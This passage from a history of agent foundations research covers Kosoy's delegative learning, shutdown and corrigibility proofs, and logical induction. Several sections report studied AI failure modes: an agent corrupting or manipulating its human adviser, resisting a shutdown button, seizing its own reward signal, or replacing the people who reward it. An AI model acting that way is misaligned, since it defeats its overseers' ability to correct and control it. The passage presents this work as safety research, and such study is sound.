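- In every situation, the adviser has at least some minimum probability, ε, of taking a nearly optimal action.

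The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes both how the environment works and how the adviser would behave in it. In the algorithm from Kosoy's 2019 paper, the agent makes a decision as follows:

1. It picks a hypothesis by Thompson sampling, as in the work on the grain of truth problem, and keeps it for a fixed number of rounds.
2. It finds the best action according to that hypothesis.
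3. It checks this action against every hypothesis still on its list. If any of them implies that the adviser would never take the action here, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
4. It updates its probabilities on what it sees, and discards any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

In the example with two actions, the agent begins with two equally likely hypotheses. Suppose it picks the one in which *a* is safe, so it considers taking *a*. Under the other hypothesis, *a* leads to a trap and a sane adviser would never take it, so the agent delegates to the adviser. The adviser takes *a*, which rules out the other hypothesis. From the next round on, the agent takes *a* without asking.

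The agent can learn where a trap is without ever seeing it. An action is safe if the adviser might take it under every remaining hypothesis and one of those hypotheses is true, because a sane adviser never takes an unsafe action. The agent can still go wrong if it discards the true hypothesis after an unlucky run of observations, but the algorithm keeps the probability of this low.

Kosoy's guarantee limits the agent's regret, meaning the reward it loses. If the agent plans over about *n* rounds, its total regret grows no faster than *n*^(3/4), and it delegates on the order of *n*^(1/4) times. When the planning period becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on total regret becomes only 1,000 times larger, so the limit on average regret per round falls to a tenth. The number of delegations rises about tenfold.

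This guarantee applies in the long run, which can be very long. In the 2019 paper, the limit that holds for every hypothesis also contains a factor of *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, that factor is 1,000. Even if every other factor were 1, the agent would have to plan over more than a trillion rounds before the guarantee ruled out losing all the reward. Kosoy expected other limits to be possible, for instance in terms of the number of states and actions.

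A commenter, Michael Cohen, suspected that the October result covered only environments where the agent can always return to earlier states, which would exclude traps. He pointed to a step in the proof that discards unreachable states. But that step discards only states the agent cannot reach from its starting point, so any trap it could fall into stays in the model, as in the example with two actions.

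### Advisers who can be corrupted or cannot cope

An agent might also make its human adviser unreliable by manipulating them or interfering with their messages. Kosoy's October post includes "corrupt" states, in which neither the advice nor the reward is meaningful. The guarantee still holds if the adviser, while uncorrupted, never takes an action that could lead to such a state, and if good alternatives are available. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, which Kosoy posted on 30 November 2017, gives a simple case where corrupting the adviser requires an action that the adviser would never choose. The agent learns to avoid that action just as it learns to avoid a trap. The post also allows for an adviser who becomes only partly unreliable.

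Kosoy called the October assumptions unrealistic for people. They also excluded the use she cared about most, preventing catastrophes that people cannot prevent by themselves. If a disaster is already approaching, any delay adds to the danger, so an adviser who never loses long-term value would already have to be handling it perfectly.

In November she relaxed this condition and let the adviser make some dangerous mistakes until the threat was over. Her example resembles a search for an *n*-bit code that will stop a catastrophe. The adviser has some ability to recognise the right code but searches at random. This takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps, each with a small risk of disaster, so for large *n* the adviser almost certainly fails.

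The agent has a fixed list of candidate codes, one for each hypothesis, and can use the adviser's reactions to tell which is right. As *n* grows, the agent's probability of failure approaches zero. Much of its advantage comes from this short list. The result shows that an agent can combine its own knowledge with a weak adviser's judgement, but someone still has to supply a list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

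Kosoy presented the main result at a machine learning workshop in 2019. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2019), says that she left out the work on corruption for lack of space and that the paper also omits the work on catastrophes. According to MIRI, the protection against traps also covers harmful changes an agent might make to itself.

### What each approach expects of people

Under utility indifference, the agent has no incentive to interfere when the programmers press the shutdown button, even if they press it for a bad reason or at random. But the programmers have to notice that something is wrong and reach a button that the agent has had no reason to maintain. They also have to write down in advance what a safe shutdown is.

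Delegation depends much more on good human judgement. The adviser doesn't need to supervise the agent or know when it is about to make a mistake, because the agent decides when to ask. But when asked, the adviser must always or nearly always avoid disaster, and the agent must start with an accurate idea of how a competent adviser behaves. One reader asked Kosoy why anyone should expect such a person to exist, since judging an AI's options might require understanding its whole model of the world.

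The two methods also differ in what happens when the agent's goal is wrong. When someone presses the button, an indifferent agent learns only that it should stop. In Kosoy's first version, the agent learns what to value by watching the adviser. In the October version, it sees the reward directly, and the guarantee is only that it will do well by that reward. If the programmers have rewarded the wrong thing, the agent can have low regret and still pursue the wrong goal.

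Kosoy's later proposals have met an objection similar to the one about the adviser. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* pointed out that one of her newer schemes still needs people to behave well in certain ways, such as by giving accurate estimates of the probability of success.

### Later attempts to formalise shutdown

Researchers have disagreed about how much the 2015 paper proved. Some think it made corrigibility seem harder than it is, and that Armstrong's method, with a known change to stop the agent managing the news, solves the narrow problem of switching an agent from one goal to another. At least one later paper works out Armstrong's methods in detail, with proofs. In 2016, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau published a related method, called interruptibility, for agents that make a long series of decisions.

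Other results support Fallenstein's doubts. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly meet two conditions that both look desirable: choosing sensibly between bets that leave the probability of shutdown unchanged, and having a weak form of indifference to shutdown. Fallenstein's agent with the unreliable wire was an early example of this conflict, since it became indifferent by giving up sensible betting.

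The 2015 conditions remain in use. Nayebi (2026), in a paper for a workshop on machine ethics, restates all five as a definition of corrigibility. Nayebi keeps the safety goals separate from the reward for good performance and ranks them above it, rather than trying to balance work and shutdown within a single utility function. Nayebi proves that the safety goals still take priority when the agent only approximates them.

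An agent that accepts shutdown can be defined mathematically, and under Nayebi's assumptions it provably behaves as it should. Ranking safety first also directly answers the question of how much work an agent should give up to stay controllable, although a designer still has to prevent the endless checking that Soares and colleagues warned about.

The guarantee doesn't extend to an agent that an attacker has altered. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such agent, whether it will remain safe. But if the question covers only a limited number of future steps, an auditor can check the answer in a reasonable time. The developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to convince the auditor of the result without revealing how the system works.

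## Logical uncertainty and logical induction, 2015 to 2018

An agent deciding whether to act or ask for advice has to estimate what each option would lead to, and it often can't finish the calculation in time. Wei Dai's 2009 decision theory left such estimates to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". In September 2016 five MIRI researchers published logical induction, a theory of how these estimates should behave. The theory grew out of a narrower problem that Scott Garrabrant had been working on in forum posts since 2015, and it became the institute's best-known result of the period.

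### Why probability theory assumes omniscience

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the result of an unfinished calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. People can use Bayes' theorem to revise their beliefs when they observe something new, such as how a coin landed, but someone unsure about this digit has nothing left to observe.

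Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digits of π. It requires that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let B be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, arithmetic proves it, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same argument makes the reasoner certain that the digit is not a 7. Either way, the reasoner must assign B the correct probability, 0 or 1, before doing any arithmetic.

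The usual defence of the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. This defence has the same fault. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also win for certain against someone who thinks it equally likely to be even or odd, so by this standard anyone who hasn't finished the arithmetic is irrational.

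The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rule until somebody has proved the implication. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short version of the logical induction paper, points out that this leaves open what probability to assign before then.

When MIRI announced Garrabrant's first paper on the subject, it quoted a forum post describing a common way around the problem. Researchers assumed that the reasoner already knew everything the axioms imply, and assigned probabilities only to sentences the axioms leave undecided. This doesn't help with the digits of π, because the axioms determine all of them. Garrabrant instead wanted an algorithm that gives every sentence a probability within a time limit, long before anyone could prove or disprove it.

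### The Benford test

According to Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, the project began with a chance meeting in December 2013, when Garrabrant described an idea about logical uncertainty to Abram Demski, an acquaintance from a local LessWrong meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person trying to do the same thing. They visited MIRI in August 2014 and discussed the probability that some very late digit is 0. Soon afterwards, Garrabrant proposed a concrete version of the question, called the Benford test, to their research group.

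In many collections of numbers, the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), a pattern known as Benford's law. The probability is about 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. A number begins with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. Each multiplication by 3 adds about 0.477 to the logarithm. Over many multiplications, the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of them fall below 0.301.

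In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) consider a sequence of powers of 3 that grows too fast to calculate. The first two numbers are 3³ = 27 and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. They think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit.

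An algorithm passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns to the sentence "the *n*th number begins with 1" approaches log₁₀(2), or about 30.1%, as *n* increases, even though it has far too little time to calculate the digit. Each such sentence is either true or false, but 30.1% is the best quick estimate, based on how often similar sentences are true.

The forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* had originally stated the test using Ackermann numbers, which also grow extremely fast. When *n* is a power of 10, the *n*th Ackermann number is too, so it begins with 1. The correct probability of a leading 1 was 100% in those cases and 30.1% in the rest. The paper uses only powers of 3, so it needs no such exception.

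The test assumes that no quick method predicts these digits better than chance, which nobody had proved. Garrabrant believed this assumption, but told a commenter that a sceptic could substitute any other sequence that seemed random enough. A programmer can also easily cheat by writing 0.301 into the program. The generalised Benford test prevents this by requiring one algorithm to find the right probability, *p*, for every easily recognised sequence of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin.

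The paper makes "looks like" exact. Suppose a program *k* bits long works within the time limit and picks out some of the sentences in the sequence. Among the first *m* sentences it picks, the fraction that are true must differ from *p* by less than

*c* × *k* × √(log log *m*) / √*m*

where *c* is the same for every program. If *c* were 1, a 20-bit program that picked a million sentences could not find a fraction more than about 3 percentage points from *p*. Real coin tosses meet this condition with probability 1, and a limit that shrank any faster would rule them out.

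### How an algorithm passes it

Garrabrant's group failed for about six months to find an algorithm that passed the test. One attempt followed Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI. A similar strategy could pass a weaker test, in which the algorithm knows it will face only the Benford sentences, but failed when those were mixed with others. Garrabrant (2015) posted the failed attempt in the same forum series on 22 June because the failure was surprising and instructive.

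The algorithm that worked dates from March 2015. To judge sentence number *N*, it tries every probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/*N* and tests each one with pairs of short programs:

1. A challenger program picks a class of sentences that includes number *N*, looking for one in which the proposed probability seems wrong.
2. A defender program picks another class that includes number *N*.
3. The algorithm counts how many sentences in both classes are true, as far as it can check in the time allowed. The score is high if the defender is long, or if the fraction of true sentences is far from the proposed probability. A large sample makes a discrepancy count for more, and a long challenger makes it count for less.
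4. For each challenger, the algorithm uses the defender with the lowest score. It then outputs the probability whose most damaging challenger scores lowest.

For the Benford sentences, a probability of 30.1% is easy to defend. The defender can pick exactly those sentences, and no challenger can find a subset in which the fraction of true sentences is far from 30.1%. If the proposed probability is 50%, the challenger picks the Benford sentences. Whatever short program the defender uses, about 30.1% of the sentences in the overlap will be true, so the gap from 50% becomes harder to attribute to chance as the sample grows.

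The running time is at most about *N*⁴ · *T* log *T*, where *T* is the time limit for each simulated program. For the thousandth sentence, *N*⁴ alone is a trillion. Garrabrant called the algorithm "really hacky and ugly" and expected writing it up to be a chore.

In May 2015 Garrabrant attended a MIRI workshop that set aside time for writing forum posts, and began using the posts as motivation while working on a paper about the Benford test. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* includes a proof that the algorithm passes the test, with the same two lemmas as the paper. MIRI announced the paper on 30 September. A revised version by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, appeared in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence in July 2016.

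The algorithm gives each numbered sentence only one probability, but it can give a statement new probabilities by adding pairs of negations, which do not change its meaning. These probabilities approach 1 if the statement is provable and 0 if it is disprovable, but they may never settle if it is neither. No one knew whether an algorithm could pass the test and also settle in the long run on coherent probabilities, which obey the ordinary rules of probability.

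Garrabrant posted several approaches to this problem on the forum. Another post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* described coherent probabilities in terms of the new framework. *Benford Test with Gaps* added undecidable sentences to the true and false ones. Garrabrant knew of no algorithm that could handle this mixture, and proved that a similar but stronger requirement could not be met.

### Kosoy's optimal predictors

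Vanessa Kosoy was studying the same kind of uncertainty using complexity theory. On the forum she called her algorithms optimal predictors. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) developed the theory under a new name, and Alex Appel later became a co-author.

Her example is a bet on whether the number on a passing car's plate, 7614829, is prime. A friend guesses that it isn't and offers odds of 10 to 1. Roughly 6% of whole numbers near this size are prime. This one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to about 22%. That justifies accepting the bet, even though the number turns out not to be prime, since it equals 271 × 28,099.

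Kosoy starts with a yes-or-no question about an input *x*, such as whether a number is prime, and a probability distribution from which the inputs come. Let *L*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator *P* must run in polynomial time, so its running time can't grow faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the basic version of her definition, *P* is optimal if for every other polynomial-time estimator *Q*,

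E[(*P*(*x*) − *L*(*x*))²] ≤ E[(*Q*(*x*) − *L*(*x*))²] + *ε*

where E is the average over inputs and *ε* becomes negligible as the problems grow.

A forecaster minimizes its expected squared error by reporting the probability it actually believes. Suppose 22% of the inputs are prime and no fast method gives any more information about which ones. Always answering 0.22 gives an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with 0.22 for always answering 0 and 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

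Kosoy's criterion averages over many instances of one problem, using a distribution that someone has to specify, while the Benford test concerns behavior in the limit along a single list of all sentences. The Benford test also sets a requirement only for sequences that look random, whereas Kosoy's criterion requires an estimator to match every fast competitor, whether or not there is a pattern to find.

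Kosoy doubted that every sentence should have a probability. People who bet on whether 7614829 is prime can settle the bet within a known time. A bet that there are no odd perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors) might never end, since checking numbers one by one can never confirm it. A proof would settle the bet only for people who were certain that its axioms were consistent.

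Her criterion can also be harder to satisfy. She proved that optimal estimators of one kind exist for any such problem, but only if they receive "advice", a short string for each problem size that need not be computable. In her construction, the advice is the best short program for the problem. The estimator needs no advice if a computer can quickly generate example inputs with answers that are right on average. It then tries all short programs on the examples and uses the one with the smallest error.

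### From the test to a betting market

Garrabrant spent the rest of 2015 trying to combine the Benford test with coherence. In July Garrabrant defined an intermediate goal, inductive coherence, and a few months later Benja Fallenstein showed that a modified version of an earlier method of Demski's achieved it. By November Garrabrant had a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test. It combined the predictions of many hypotheses, each of which could "sleep" on days when it had no prediction.

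Garrabrant found the solution in February 2016 while walking to work. It uses an imaginary gambler who sees the algorithm's probabilities each day, chooses when to bet and starts with a limited amount of money. One type of gambler can win without limit if the algorithm fails the Benford test, and another can if its probabilities don't become coherent. Requiring that no such gambler can win without limit therefore covers both goals.

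Jessica Taylor pointed out that the gamblers' bets should depend continuously on the probabilities, as in the work on reflective oracles. The same day, Taylor and Garrabrant proved that some market could resist all such gamblers, and that resisting them was enough for both goals. In Garrabrant's account, the researchers spent the next six months tidying the theory, and for much of that time they were unsure whether to make it public.

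The Benford test and the proof that an algorithm could pass it appeared on the forum before they appeared in the 2015 paper. The gambling criterion was developed at MIRI's office and became public with the September 2016 paper.

### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each sentence as a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents then represents a probability of 75%. The exact definition has four parts:

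- A **market** is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence a rational price from 0 to 1.
- A **deductive process** is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, each containing the one before. For example, the set for day *n* could contain every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters in Peano arithmetic (PA).
- A **trader** has a strategy for each day that says how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices so far. An efficiently computable trader is one that a program can write out in time polynomial in the number of the day.
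- A **plausible world** on day *n* labels every sentence true or false. The labels must respect "and", "or" and "not", and must make everything in that day's deductive set true.

Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value in world W of everything the trader holds after *n* days, including the cash it has paid or received. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : *n* ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day *n* }

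has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, it can gain without limit while risking only a finite amount. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

The paper's simplest trader buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day in a market that always prices it at 50 cents. Suppose the deductive process first includes this sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares, and it could still lose all of it because the sentence is false in some plausible worlds. From day 10 each share is worth $1 in every plausible world. After 100 days the trader has paid $50 for shares worth $100. It exploits the market because its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day, while its possible loss never exceeded $4.50.

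A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. If a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, it pays $5. Once the deductive process includes "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. This strategy doesn't depend on which sentence is true or what either one means.

### Building a market that no trader can exploit

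Traders respond to the prices they help set, which causes a problem for a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If a trader buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise, no price is stable. If the amount it buys or sells changes continuously with the price, there must be a price between its buying and selling prices at which it trades nothing, and the market can settle there.

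In outline, the construction works as follows:

1. List all efficiently computable traders, and bring one more into the market each day.
2. Make a version of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and scale down its bets so that it can't lose more than that budget in any plausible world.
3. Combine them into one large trader, giving trader *k* with budget *b* a weight of 1/2^(*k*+*b*).
4. Each day, search for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $1/2ⁿ in any world, where *n* is the number of the day.

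Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search will succeed. The argument uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the combined trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the trades are continuous, the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm needs only a close enough approximation of these prices.

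The combined trader's total gain stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted versions could too. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that version's winnings and lose at most $2 on all the other versions together. Its gains would then grow without limit, which contradicts the $1 bound, so no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market.

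### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive each of the inductor's other properties by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For example, the price of every sentence must converge, because if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share near 40 cents and sell it near 60.

The prices also become coherent in the limit. Together with the Benford result, this answers the question that the 2015 paper left open. An algorithm can easily reach coherence in the limit by waiting for proofs, but a logical inductor can also price provable statements accurately before their proofs are found. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For each input *n*, running the program would prove that the output is one of these three. The inductor's price for this statement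 on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, even if the program would take vastly longer than *n* days to finish.

When there is no pattern to find, the inductor's prices approach the right frequency. For example, if no efficient method predicts certain very late digits of π, the inductor gives each digit about a 10% probability of being a 7 until it has time to calculate it. This is a new form of the generalised Benford test.

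Unproved sentences never become certain. Imagine a trader that spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. If the price of a sentence that PA cannot disprove approached zero, this trader would collect unlimited shares, and in some plausible world each would be worth $1. So the price must stay above some positive level.

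For any computable function *f*, the probability that an inductor based on PA assigns on day *n* to "no proof of a contradiction in PA has *f*(*n*) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as *n* grows. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so the inductor's probability for "PA is consistent" stays strictly between 0 and 1.

An inductor can also assess its own future prices. Very roughly, on the condition that it will later assign a sentence a probability above 95%, it already assigns that sentence a probability of at least about 95%. The Löbian obstacle prevents agents that rely on formal proof from trusting their own reasoning so freely. The inductor avoids paradox by being slightly imprecise. For sentences such as "my price on day *n* will be below 80 cents", its prices settle so close to 80 cents that traders can't tell which side they will fall on.

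### Slow and uncertain convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". As they define it, the algorithm searches for prices by checking each candidate against every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false, and 100 sentences can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways.

Even with more computing power, no program could calculate in general how long to wait for an inductor's prices to become accurate. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price must be within that margin of $1. Someone could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking whether its price is ever outside a margin after the day calculated for it. One search would always succeed, because the price of a non-theorem stays some distance below $1. The two searches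 together would therefore decide whether any sentence is a theorem, and no program can do that.

The guarantees also don't cover any particular day. If someone sets every price to zero on day 23 and changes nothing else, the market is still a logical inductor. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the criterion describes good reasoning, since a reasoner with limited time needs sensible beliefs by a deadline. "Logical Induction" claims only that the criterion captures a portion of good reasoning, and offers as evidence that many properties earlier researchers had wanted follow from this one condition.

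Some of those properties are incompatible. In 1964 Haim Gaifman formalised the idea that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a general law should become certain of it. Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can approximate beliefs that meet this condition and are also open-minded and even weakly coherent. A logical inductor therefore stays unsure of some true general laws.

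### Why it was hard to base decisions on prices

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions or decide which questions to think about. An agent might use these probabilities to estimate its reward conditional on taking each action, then choose the action with the highest estimate. In an April 2017 forum post, Garrabrant described two major obstacles to this approach.

The market gets no evidence about actions that the agent doesn't take. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10, and the market's prices imply that taking the $10 would bring nothing. The agent takes the $5 every time. A trader who bets that the $10 is worthless loses money only if the agent takes it, so the mistaken estimate may never be corrected. Modal UDT, the agent that searches for proofs about its actions, avoids a similar problem because of the order in which it searches, but a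 market has no equivalent protection.

The agent could sometimes act at random to test its estimates, but this can mislead it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that knows the agent usually takes both boxes will leave the opaque one empty. If the agent then unpredictably takes only that box as an experiment, it finds nothing and lowers its estimate of the payoff from taking one box. It does not learn what would happen if it reliably took only one.

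Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns updateless decisions. In a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, the predictor pays $10,000 if the digit is even, but only to an agent that would have paid $100 had it been odd. Before anyone calculates the digit, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. But the market's prices keep updating on new information about π, and once they show that the digit is odd, paying looks like just a loss of $100.

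Late in 2017 Demski proposed choosing a policy with prices from an earlier day and using later knowledge only to carry it out. This works for the digit of π if the earlier prices still give even odds on it. The day is hard to choose, though. Prices from too late a day already reflect the digit, while very early prices may be nonsense, since the criterion permits any prices on a finite number of days.

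### The untrollable mathematician

A logical inductor differs from a Bayesian reasoner with fixed initial beliefs that it updates on each new theorem. Demski had shown on the forum in 2016 that someone who says only true things can push such a reasoner's confidence in a statement up and down as often as they like. He called this trolling.

Suppose a mathematician's probabilities are computable and respect "and", "or" and "not". Let A be the troll's target. The troll looks for a theorem B that the mathematician considers at most 1/2 likely, assuming A is true. Such a theorem must exist. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 assuming A, every disprovable sentence would have a probability below 1/2. A program could then separate all theorems from all disprovable sentences by calculating these probabilities, and logicians have long known that no program can do that.

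The troll then presents a proof of "if A, then B", which is a theorem because B is one. If A is false, the implication holds automatically. If A is true, it holds only if B is also true, and the mathematician had given that at most an even chance. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on A fall by at least half. Starting from even odds, ten such proofs reduce the probability of A to less than 1 in 1,000. The troll can then drive the probability of A back up by doing the same to "not A".

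Sam Eisenstat found a way to prevent this, which Demski explained on the forum early in 2018. Eisenstat's mathematician imagines that nature draws sentences at random from a fixed distribution and announces them one by one, skipping any that contradict earlier ones. On hearing a theorem, the mathematician updates on nature having drawn that sentence next, not only on the sentence being true.

If the distribution gives A a 1% chance, and nothing announced so far contradicts A, then A always has at least a 1% chance of coming next, so its probability can't fall below 1%. The chance of drawing "not A" sets a ceiling in the same way. Eisenstat also showed that the mathematician's beliefs converge to a coherent set of probabilities, whatever order the troll chooses.

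So a Bayesian with the right initial beliefs can learn mathematics safely. But before a statement is proved or disproved, its probability only has to stay between 1% and 99%, so the estimate may still be poor. A logical inductor's guarantees are most useful during this period.

### Later work

In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed studying a different way to estimate mathematical quantities, using algorithms that revise an estimate when given a new informal argument. A logical inductor instead learns from traders' past success which ones to rely on, so it can reach a good estimate without giving any reason for it.

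In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer applied a similar idea directly to decisions. In their theory, hypotheses recommend actions and promise rewards. A rational agent has to keep testing any hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects to get otherwise, and follow those whose promises prove reliable. An agent that always took the $5 would eventually have to test a hypothesis that promised $10. They proved that such agents learn to value bets on unpredictable digits of π at their average payoff, and worked out which strategies the agents can settle on when they play against each other.

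## Contributors, activity and the dispute over machine learning, 2015 to 2017

A small group of people who worked for MIRI or alongside it produced logical induction and most of the research on the forum. Anyone could read their work, but few outsiders contributed to it. Some readers doubted that such theory would ever help with real AI systems, and from 2015 to 2017 they argued about this with MIRI's researchers on the forum, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

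### The main authors

MIRI began 2015 with three full-time researchers and ended it with six, according to Malo Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*. That year it also started paying its research associates, who were based at other institutions and had mostly been unpaid. The forum's main authors were:

| Author | Position | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI researcher | Modal UDT, reflective oracles, utility indifference |
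| Patrick LaVictoire | MIRI researcher from March 2015 | Provability logic, bargaining |
| Jessica Taylor | MIRI researcher from August 2015 | Reflective oracles, alignment of learning systems |
| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI associate, then researcher from December 2015 | Logical uncertainty, counterfactuals |
| Ryan Carey | MIRI assistant research fellow from September 2016 | Online learning |
| Stuart Armstrong | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford; MIRI associate | Corrigibility and other methods of control |
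| Vanessa Kosoy | MIRI associate | Optimal predictors, learning with an adviser |
| Abram Demski | MIRI associate | Logical uncertainty, decision theory |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | MIRI associate | Self-reference, decision theory |
| Kaj Sotala | MIRI associate | Concept learning, human values |
| Sam Eisenstat | MIRI collaborator | Counterfactuals, logical uncertainty |
| Paul Christiano | Independent of MIRI; at OpenAI by February 2017 | Reflective oracles, AI control |
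| Vladimir Slepnev | Veteran of the private decision theory list | Modal UDT |

At least ten of these thirteen people held paid positions with MIRI at some point in the period. MIRI also sponsored a solitary retreat where Armstrong came up with 16 ideas for controlling AI, and he wrote up each of them within about a month.

### How much they wrote and who answered

Bourgon counted 139 top-level posts by MIRI's researchers and collaborators in 2015, or between two and three a week. The figure excludes comments and posts by people with no connection to MIRI. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) has no matching count, so it is unclear whether posting rose or fell in 2016. The forum was still in regular use that autumn, when MIRI (2016) listed three new posts in its November newsletter.

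MIRI used forum posts as one measure of its output. On 11 June 2015, Nate Soares, its new executive director, was asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how MIRI measured its success. He listed forum posts first, then papers, conferences and workshop attendance. He also included the number of people outside MIRI's staff who had produced a technical result. He considered progress on the core problems important but hard to measure, so he also tracked these numbers.

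Some results were available only on the forum for a long time. When Bourgon wrote his review in July 2016, Kosoy had not formally published her theory of optimal estimators, but much of it was already on the forum. Members also corrected each other in posts. At a workshop in 2015, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about proof length and counterfactuals. Eisenstat found a counterexample to it and then another to the revised version.

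Many posts got little response. In the archive, a technical post by Benson-Tilsen from 10 December 2015 has no comments, and one by Kosoy from 20 December has two. But a post by Taylor from the same day has 15.

Much of the discussion probably took place in person. In 2017 Wei Dai found it strange that so few people had commented on Christiano's ideas online, and asked MIRI for invitations to any workshops about them in case the real discussion was happening there. According to Bourgon, MIRI's 2015 workshops and summer programme led directly to job offers for Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász, a co-author of the work on cooperating programs.

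The forum had readers beyond its contributors. Daniel Dewey, who assessed MIRI's research for a major funder in 2017, named the forum among the sites that had shaped his view of the institute. But there is little sign that it attracted many new contributors from universities or industry, although MIRI had created it partly for them.

### The argument about unlimited computing power

The dispute over theory began in the LessWrong thread that announced the forum in March 2015. A reader who disliked the rule against general machine learning posts then attacked the research itself. The reader argued that real AI systems would contain nothing like AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power, so time spent on such models was probably wasted. The reader said experience suggested that the first superintelligent systems would combine many specialised techniques, as the human mind seems to.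 In the reader's view, AIXI had shown only that intelligence is simple in theory when practical limits are ignored, so all the difficulty lay in the practicalities.

Taylor replied that making an AI safe is fundamentally easier with unlimited computing power. If nobody could solve the easier version of the problem, it was hard to say much about the harder one. AIXI gave a simple account of intelligence, but no one had an equally simple account of a safe AI, even an impractical one. The critic accepted that "everything is easier on a hypercomputer" but denied that a solution for such a machine would carry over to systems built on different principles.

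Taylor answered that a theory can specify what a component must do without specifying how. A programmer can use a learning algorithm without knowing how the computer translates its code. Similarly, a safe design could call for a component that learns accurately from examples, and engineers could later supply whichever technique did this best. But Taylor acknowledged that good results on past data don't guarantee that such a component will work when conditions change.

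Both sides cited the history of computing. Taylor pointed out that Alan Turing worked out the basis of computer science before anyone had a sufficiently general computer. Others answered that Charles Babbage had designed one nearly a century earlier, and that Konrad Zuse built a working machine for practical use, perhaps without knowing of Turing's work. The critic thought theory and practice usually advance together, and wanted MIRI to start with existing systems, such as recommendation engines that show whisky advertisements to alcoholics.

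Another reader gave examples of what researchers had already learned about safety from AIXI. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that some agents of this type would seize control of their own reward signal rather than do the work it was meant to reward. That same year, Dewey showed that an agent rewarded by people would try to replace them with a more reliable source of reward. These results identify possible problems without relying on the details of any real machine, but they don't show how likely a given machine is to have them.

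Lastly, the critic objected that a theory-first programme is of no use until it is nearly complete, and expected human-level AI in 10 to 15 years, between 2025 and 2030. Taylor thought that timeline fairly unlikely. Taylor agreed that partial solutions might be worth having in case it proved right, but did not know a good way to make them.

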